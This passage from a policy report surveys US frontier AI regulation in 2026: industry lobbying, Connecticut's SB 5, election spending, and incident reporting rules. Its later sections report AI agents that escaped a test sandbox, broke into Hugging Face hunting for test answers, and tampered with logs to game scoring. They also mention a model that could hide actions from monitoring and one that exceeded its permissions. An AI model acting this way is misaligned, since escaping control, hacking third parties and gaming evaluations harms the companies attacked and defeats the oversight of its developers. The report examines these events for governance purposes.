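| Anthropic | Supports state laws | Agreed to hire an auditor under the accord | – | Takes part in CAISI's voluntary tests | – | Sept. 29, 2026 |
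| Google | – | Agreed to hire an auditor under the accord | – | Takes part in CAISI's voluntary tests | – | Sept. 29, 2026 |
| Meta | Funds a group that opposes state regulation | Agreed to hire an auditor under the accord | – | – | – | Sept. 29, 2026 |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | – | – | July 27, 2026 |
| xAI | Challenges state laws in court | Agreed to hire an auditor under the accord | – | – | – | Sept. 29, 2026 |
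| Andreessen Horowitz, through Leading the Future | One national framework that preempts state laws | – | – | – | – | Sept. 16, 2026 |

The entries for BSA and ITI are weaker evidence of support for audits than they appear, because an association can support a 269-page draft as a whole and still want its audit provisions removed. The liability column has the fewest entries. OpenAI comes close to addressing liability when Lehane writes that policy should prevent harm instead of relying mainly on accountability afterward. The company also endorsed SB 813, which gives audits some weight as evidence in lawsuits.

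### What membership and business models may explain

The organizations have not given the following reasons themselves. They are inferences from what the companies sell and who belongs to each association.

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish safety frameworks and employ safety staff, so complying with a law that requires these things costs them relatively little and may cost a new rival more. Their support for such a law is therefore weak evidence that it is demanding, though this doesn't make their safety arguments wrong. Support for a rule that a company does not currently meet, or would struggle to meet, would be stronger evidence.

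Most businesses in a broad association will never train a frontier model. They run shops and social networks or sell office software, and the state laws that affect them concern children, hiring and chatbots. This may be why CCIA and NetChoice talk more about age checks than about catastrophic risk. They opposed Connecticut's bill partly because it would lead to age checks, whereas OpenAI supports SB 1119's requirement that companion chatbots estimate or check users' ages.

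Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many companies. The Los Angeles Times mentions OpenAI, the coding start-up Cursor and the AI ranking site LM Arena. A federal law that covered only frontier developers would leave most start-ups like Cursor and LM Arena under state rules on the use of AI, so the firm has more to gain from broad preemption than OpenAI does.

Disagreement can also exist within a single company. OpenAI says it has supported New York's RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, is among the largest donors to Leading the Future, which spent millions to keep the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, out of Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that they are independent of the election groups linked to them, but according to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI's global policy chief was reportedly involved in conceiving Leading the Future.

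### Connecticut's SB 5

Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 directly tested the associations' arguments about state law. The bill covers AI companions, hiring tools, synthetic media, state agencies' use of AI and workforce training. Its only frontier safety provision protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. The official committee report (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) describes the bill's purpose as protecting residents while supporting responsible innovation.

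At a hearing on March 4, CCIA (2026) opposed SB 5, warning that the bill's definitions could cover ordinary tools such as customer service chats and office software. It also expected the bill to push companies to check ages and therefore collect more sensitive data. It asked only for amendments to SB 4, a privacy bill heard the same day, so it was not rejecting all state regulation.

Other business groups tried to change SB 5. On April 29, the Consumer Technology Association asked a House leader to narrow the bill and align it with emerging national standards (CTA, 2026). CBIA, the state's main business association, also worked to limit some provisions and backed the sections on workforce training, according to its article *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026).

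The legislature passed the bill two days after CTA's letter. The votes were 131 to 17 in the House and 32 to 4 in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026).

NetChoice asked Governor Ned Lamont for a veto on May 6, and CCIA did the same on May 7. The letter from NetChoice (2026) makes three main arguments:

- **Free speech.** Social media companies would have to show a health warning that fills 75% of the screen for 30 seconds on a user's first visit each day. NetChoice points to a federal appeals court that blocked a San Francisco rule requiring soda warnings to fill 20% of an advertisement.
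- **A patchwork.** Companies would face different rules in Connecticut, Colorado, Texas and California while Washington was working on a national framework.
- **Duplication.** Consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws already apply to AI.

The free speech argument is the most convincing of these, but it concerns social media, not frontier models. The letter's facts give weaker support to the patchwork argument. NetChoice writes that many of the states' obligations "directly conflict" but does not name two that a company could not both obey. It cites Connecticut's threshold of 10^26 operations as part of the burden, although the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same number. It also cites Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination, which the state replaced eight days after the letter.

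NetChoice also argued that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk was too vague because people could misuse almost any capable model. The criticism has some merit when a developer must decide which employee complaints qualify. But a complaint leads to an internal investigation and does not by itself prevent the company from releasing a model.

Lamont had seemed a promising target. He had long worried that regulation would hurt business, and his veto threat stopped an earlier AI bill in 2025. But this year, CT Mirror reports, he reached a deal with the bill's lead author, Senator James Maroney, before it passed. A veto would have broken that deal, and legislators would probably have overridden it. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber (101 representatives and 24 senators), and the bill had passed with 131 votes in the House and 32 in the Senate.

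Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 on May 27, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). Most of the law took effect on October 1, and the state attorney general alone enforces most provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Employers do not have to notify workers about new hiring tools until October 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026). The associations failed to defeat the bill or secure a veto, but business groups may still have influenced the text before it passed.

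### Lobbying and model bills

Companies and associations that lobby Congress must file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The reports list total spending, the lobbyists' names, the issues or bills they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. This shows who lobbied on a subject, but filers do not have to disclose whether the client supported a bill or which members its lobbyists met. If an association reported $500,000 for a quarter and listed the FRONTIER Act among 20 bills, it might have spent most of the money on that bill or almost none.

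A group can also influence laws by supplying the text. A model bill is a draft that a group offers to legislators in several states, who can introduce it with few changes. OpenAI's reverse federalism similarly encourages other states to copy existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. Advocacy groups supply text too, and both SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act incorporate Fathom's proposal for independent verification organizations.

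Small legislatures with few expert staff benefit from a tested draft, and companies benefit from similar laws across states. But the group promoting a model law may end up deciding what counts as essential. Lehane, for example, included whistleblower protection in OpenAI's list of federal requirements in July but left it off the list of core elements for states. A state that followed his list exactly would have a law without whistleblower protection, like New York's.

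### Who paid for the election groups

Leading the Future consists of a main super PAC, one affiliate for Democratic candidates (Think Big), one for Republicans (American Mission), and Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors. The network says it raised $125 million in 2025 across all its groups. Its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for that period (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* reports that the network had passed $140 million by spring 2026.

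Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in 2025. By June 2026, the Los Angeles Times put donations tied to their firm at $100 million. Other donors include the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway. In September, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

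On the other side, Public First Action had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. This network also has undisclosed donors. Its candidate committees include Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats, and Defending Our Values, for Republicans. Guardrails Alliance, a separate super PAC that started in June, also opposes industry-backed candidates.

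The totals below come from CNBC's count of FEC filings up to October 20, as summarized in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. They cover independent expenditures, which are ads and other spending that groups do not coordinate with candidates.

| Spending on federal candidates | Leading the Future network | Groups for stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
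| General election | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Sum of these | About $34 million | $39 million |

The groups that favor stronger safeguards spent slightly more on candidates than the industry network did, although Leading the Future had raised more money. CNBC's overall total was about $78.5 million, about $5.5 million more than the sum of these rows, and the summary does not attribute the difference to either side. The count also does not cover the last two weeks of the campaign.

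Some technology donors gave far more to party politics in general. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million to support Republicans in Texas. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the cycle, mainly to Republicans. These sums served many purposes, so they are weak evidence of the donors' positions on AI policy.

### Results in the races they entered

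Leading the Future spent money in 36 House and Senate races. Its ads often avoided AI. The first one for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a Trump conservative and mentioned only investment in American technology.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Think Big: $8.3 million against Alex Bores; Jobs and Democracy: about $15 million for him | Bores lost, 35% to 39% |
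| Texas House, four Republican primaries | Leading the Future: $1.4 million in total | All four won or reached a runoff |
| Illinois 8th, Democratic primary | Think Big: $1.1 million for Melissa Bean | Bean won |
| North Carolina, Democratic primary | A Public First committee: more than $1.6 million for Rep. Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| Florida 25th | Think Big: $310,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Defending Our Values: almost $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), both in the primaries | Moskowitz beat Singer in November |
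| South Carolina Senate | American Mission and a linked group: $4.8 million for Sen. Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | American Mission: more than $500,000 for Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance: more than $1 million against him | Flint won the primary and lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st | American Mission: more than $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | Buckhout won the primary and lost in November |
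| California House | Guardrails Alliance: more than $1 million against Rep. Jimmy Gomez (D) and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres | Gonzalez-Torres won |

Both networks spent most of their money in primaries and gave little to contested races in November. Leading the Future's general election candidates were mostly in safe seats. Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans, several of whom lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. Wiener was ahead when the article appeared.

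Leading the Future also supported Obernolte in his June 2 primary, as part of a $750,000 round of spending on House primaries in California and Washington state. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* quotes the group's praise for "proven legislative champions". The group announced its support before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft on June 4, so the support doesn't show what the group thought of the draft's mandatory audits.

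### Why a win does not show that money caused it

Election groups often choose candidates who are likely to win anyway. If a group supports 20 candidates who each have a 90% chance of winning without its help, it can expect 18 to win even if its ads change no votes. Leading the Future supported several front-runners, including Representative Kevin Hern, who was leading a Senate primary in Oklahoma and had Trump's endorsement.

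The Montana primary shows how hard it is to separate the effect of ad spending from other causes. Al Olszewski lost to Flint by 30 points after Leading the Future bought $877,000 of ads, and he blamed the money. But Trump had endorsed Flint, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, and the ads would have had to change a very large number of votes to decide a race with that margin. Other donors matter too, and in Illinois Bean also had help from cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups.

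Bores lost by four points even though the $15 million spent in his favor exceeded the spending against him. That doesn't prove that the attack ads worked or that the money supporting him was wasted, since he might have lost by much more without it. A loss is also a poor measure of a group's spending when the group stepped in because its candidate was in trouble, as happened with Graham in the last weeks of a year in which Democrats won across the country.

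Leaders on both sides claim more than the results support. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, told Miller and colleagues that Graham's defeat shows that "being pro-data center can't help you". One race cannot show that, especially since her opponent also campaigned on other issues. Groups would get better evidence if they bought ads in randomly chosen districts and compared the votes there with those in similar districts where they bought none.

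Spending can also influence legislators who never face an ad. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to frighten members of Congress away from AI safety rules. A legislator might drop a bill after seeing what happened to Bores, whether or not the ads decided his race. That effect would show up in withdrawn or weakened bills rather than in vote counts. Still, after the election, Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, urged the new majority to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority.

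## Security safeguards and continued development

A developer can publish a safety framework without delaying its next model, but other safeguards take time or reduce sales. No state frontier law authorizes officials to order a company to stop work on a dangerous model. In 2026, developers mostly decided for themselves when to stop, including after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July.

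### What each kind of halt costs

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $10 million a day and then discovers that it is dangerous.

| Measure | Cost in this example | What can continue | Who can impose it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting a feature that brings in 5% of sales | $500,000 a day | Other sales, internal use, training | The developer |
| Delaying the release by 30 days | Up to $300 million in postponed sales | Internal use, training | The developer |
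| Pausing training | No sales at first, but later models arrive late | Sales of existing models | The developer |
| Government stop order | Any of the above | Whatever the order allows | No official under a frontier AI law |

A court could also order any of these measures under more general laws, and California is now asking one to act against OpenAI.

The right safeguard depends on the source of the risk. Restricting a feature or delaying a release protects people from what customers might do with a model, but doesn't help if the model escapes while the developer is still testing it, as happened in July.

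### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

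OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, also took part. The main dates are:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team notices an agent communicating through an unauthorized channel, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, but on-call staff decide that the test can continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
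- **July 5:** OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing.
- **July 9–13:** The agents carry out about 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face, which stops the intrusion itself.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announces the breach.
- **July 19–20:** An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests, and it connects its agents to the breach.
- **July 21:** OpenAI publicly discloses its role.

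The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has reported any injuries.

OpenAI already had a system that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run that system on these tests. The company estimates in hindsight that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Monitoring alone would not have lowered the models' scores, so wanting an accurate test does not explain why OpenAI left the system off.

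### Who heard under voluntary practice

OpenAI notified Hugging Face after making the connection on July 20, and told the public a day later. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a spokesperson's statement that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but gives no dates. Only OpenAI could stop the tests. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems, but they might then have moved on to another company.

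A detailed public account within two days of the first serious alert is a good result for a voluntary system, but it is little evidence of how often companies stay silent. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators about more than 80. If so, the public had heard about roughly a third of them. No court has tested the allegation, and many of the cases may have been minor.

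### What California's law required

SB 53 was the only state frontier law in force in July. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them clearly do not fit the known facts:

| Kind of incident | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights that causes death or injury | No, because nobody was reported hurt |
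| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, because the known damage was far below the law's thresholds |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No, for lack of an injury |
| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

The agents tried to cover up some of what they had done. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they tried to tamper with logs so that the test's scoring system would accept answers obtained by cheating. California could argue that this deceived OpenAI and undermined its monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents wanted a better score, and that altering test logs does not show an increased risk of mass death or $1 billion in damage.

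SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior." KQED reads this exception as covering OpenAI's test. That reading seems too broad, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive the company. But The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also cites a Politico report that the incident did not trigger the law.

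Even if the deception clause applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. Counted from July 19 or 20, the deadline would have been August 3 or 4, two weeks after the public announcement. The office might also have learned something from OpenAI's confidential summaries of risk from internal use, but those are normally due only every three months.

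SB 53 did not give any official the power to halt the tests. The attorney general could seek a fine if OpenAI had broken its published framework. From January, a similar breach would raise the same doubt in New York and Illinois, with a 72-hour deadline if the deception clause applied.

State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He wrote both bills and has an interest in showing that the veto was a mistake.

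### What the June 2 order required

Trump's order did not require OpenAI or any other company to report incidents. The deadline for officials to set up the voluntary testing process was August 1, after the breach. An earlier start would probably have made little difference, because the order offers the government access to models before a planned release. OpenAI never planned to release the research model and had already released GPT-5.6 Sol.

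Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes two other parts of the order that are more relevant to the case. One sets up a voluntary clearinghouse where companies and critical infrastructure operators can share software flaws, including any that a developer's agents find. The other tells the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution would be difficult here because the main federal hacking law generally requires intentional access, and OpenAI describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed."

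Officials could have asked OpenAI to stop and reminded it of its federal contracts, but the order gave them no power to insist.

### What the FRONTIER Act would have required

H.R. 9925 counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, whose author is not a lawyer, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. If the bill had been in full effect in July, that month's breach would have been a clearer case than a breakout alone, because the agents also attacked another company.

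Some doubt remains because the bill does not define the term, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. In addition, the duty would apply only if OpenAI had trained the models with more than 10^26 operations. It probably did, but OpenAI describes the size of its research model only as comparable to that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

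The larger doubt concerns the 72-hour deadline, which starts when the developer "learns facts sufficient" for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The result depends on which warning counts:

- If the July 19 alert starts the clock, the report is due on July 22.
- If OpenAI knew enough only when it connected the events on July 20, the report is due on July 23.
- If the July 5 security incident was enough, the report was due on July 8, a day before the attack on Hugging Face began.
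- If the June 27 alert was enough, the report was due on June 30.

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the earlier signs or understand what they meant. The bill does not specify whether a company "learns" something when one team knows it and the managers do not. Congress could fix this by treating anything known to an employee responsible for security as known to the company. Otherwise, companies with poor internal communication would get more time to report.

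The report would have gone to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and any participating state attorney general. Section 4 of the bill, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps these reports confidential and does not require a developer to warn a company attacked by its model. Hugging Face and the public would still have relied on OpenAI to warn them voluntarily, unless an official passed on the warning.

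The Secretary of Commerce could have ordered a halt, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The agents had obtained broad access to Hugging Face's systems and were still active inside OpenAI's network on July 19, which would have supported such a finding. But they were looking for test answers, they had caused little known damage, and OpenAI was already stopping the tests. A risk of mass death or $1 billion in damage would have been hard to show, especially because the bill does not count a fall in a company's share value toward that amount.

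An order would therefore have been most useful in deciding when OpenAI could resume testing. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, each order must state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary could have required proof that the test environment was secure. Instead, OpenAI decided for itself whether it was.

| Rules | Who would have heard, and by when | Who could have ordered a halt | Main doubt |
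|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary practice, as it happened | Hugging Face and the public by July 21; law enforcement on unknown dates | OpenAI | How many other incidents stayed private |
| SB 53 | Probably nobody; otherwise the Office of Emergency Services by August 3 or 4 | OpenAI | Whether the log tampering counts as deception |
| June 2 order | Nobody | OpenAI | Whether informal pressure would have worked |
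| H.R. 9925 | The Under Secretary and participating states by July 22 or 23, or perhaps before the attack | OpenAI or the Secretary of Commerce | When OpenAI knew enough, and whether the risk was catastrophic and imminent |

### California asks a court to act

California has since turned to the courts for a binding order. On November 16, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face hack, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company, alleging that it created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones.

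The civil penalties may be small by comparison. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

An injunction would matter more, because a judge could order specific safeguards and punish OpenAI for ignoring them. But the judge would first have to find that testing a model inside a company can endanger the public enough to be a nuisance, and then decide which safeguards are sufficient. That could take far longer than an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified.

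Bonta may also be able to use the agreement that let OpenAI restructure in 2025. The binding agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It is unclear whether this requirement covers a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

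Other states have mostly asked for information. Alabama issued a subpoena, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand by 15 states. These requests came after the breach, so they can help prevent another only if they lead to better safeguards.

### Training pauses after the breach

OpenAI shut down the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, an August report by Axios, put this pause at two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It wrote that the work had caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

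OpenAI also introduced a rule that staff should pause an activity if it triggers one of the most severe alerts and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On September 20 another research model escaped its restrictions during training and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours, which would be four times the limit if the new rule covered the alert.

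OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to test its defenses, and the agents again found ways to escape and reach the internet. The company said it fixed these weaknesses before resuming training.

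METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

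Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

### Restricted and shelved models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how a company can limit a danger and still sell the product. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra because the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI also delayed the release, which began on September 3. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

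OpenAI later dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a nearly finished model is better evidence of restraint than a promise, because it costs the company revenue. But it is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would act under less pressure. At the time, several governments were investigating the company and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a second Hugging Face breach would have been unusually damaging.

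### Embedded outside evaluators

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Evaluators working there might have noticed in May or June that agents were misusing OpenAI's network, whereas an annual audit would probably have come too late.

The value of outside investigations depends on what the investigators may see and publish. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate the July breach but limited them to events from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the missed warnings in May and June and the agents' wider access to OpenAI's systems on July 19. A narrow investigation can be quicker, and OpenAI described the other events in its own report, but outsiders could not check those descriptions in the same way.

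The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires letting investigators run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. An embedded evaluator with those rights could explain why a model misbehaved. But unless a contract or law requires otherwise, the evaluator could only give a warning, and the company would still decide whether to stop.

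### The dispute over pace

Industry insiders have warned for months that AI is developing too quickly to control. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a partial answer in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment.

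Embedded evaluators are the easiest part of the proposal to adopt alone, because they do not by themselves delay a model. Neither company promised to stop at a particular level of danger regardless of what its rivals did.

Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a model. His example supports case-by-case delays, but such delays rely on each company recognizing its own problem in time, and OpenAI missed several signs before July.

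President Trump rejected a slowdown. At the end of September, on the day he signed the voluntary accord with six companies, he promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. That promise is compatible with the accord, which calls for companies to monitor their models but sets no point at which they must stop developing them.

On September 4, state lawmakers Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading developers to make firmer commitments to each other through an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

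The trade associations have focused on questions other than whether a company should stop training a model it cannot contain. CCIA's December statements concerned differences among state laws and the design of audits.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down problematic models, according to the Los Angeles Times. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A power limited to deployment would not have covered the research model in July, because OpenAI had not deployed it.

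### Whether pausing alone makes sense

The argument for dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, is fairly strong when the danger is that customers will misuse the model. If one developer withholds a model that can help attackers, and a rival releases an equally capable one a month later, the first developer has delayed the attackers by only a month.

It is much weaker when the danger is that a developer's own model will escape. If OpenAI had stopped its tests on June 27, its agents would not have attacked Hugging Face in July, whatever Anthropic or Google was doing. The company would have lost some research time, but other people would have benefited immediately.

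A company that pauses development can still lose its lead. OpenAI's two pauses did not stop all its work, but they lasted about 25 days in total, which matters when developers release new models every few months. A binding rule for all American developers would remove much of this disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not foreign ones. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would not do so automatically, because the Secretary has to justify an order against each developer separately.

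### Whether strict rules protect large developers

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. That account is hard to reconcile with the company's later statement that it had supported SB 53.

Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specializes in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules. Jacobs (2025) reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that Andreessen Horowitz also warned that SB 53 could concentrate the market.

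The concern is reasonable for fixed costs. A monitoring team that costs $10 million a year would take up 2% of revenue for a developer just above SB 53's $500 million threshold, but 0.05% for one with $20 billion. Lawmakers could reduce the difference by paying for shared monitoring tools. Exempting small developers entirely would be riskier, because a small company's model can also escape.

So far there is little sign that SB 53 has driven investment away. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, the law's first year. But half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the total is weak evidence of whether new competitors can raise enough to challenge them.

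### Whether safeguards help adoption

California's legislature justified SB 53 partly by arguing that transparency would increase public trust in AI. OpenAI's leaders have compared safeguards to seat belts and traffic laws, which made cars safe enough for widespread use. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with evidence that customers bought more AI because of a particular safeguard. A company could provide better evidence by showing that an outside security review helped it win business customers.

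The July breach better supports a narrower claim, that safeguards can save a developer time. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the hacking test when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Using that setup in July would have made the test a poorer measure of the models' full abilities. Running the existing monitors would have used some computing power, but if they had stopped the agents in time, OpenAI might have avoided at least its first pause.
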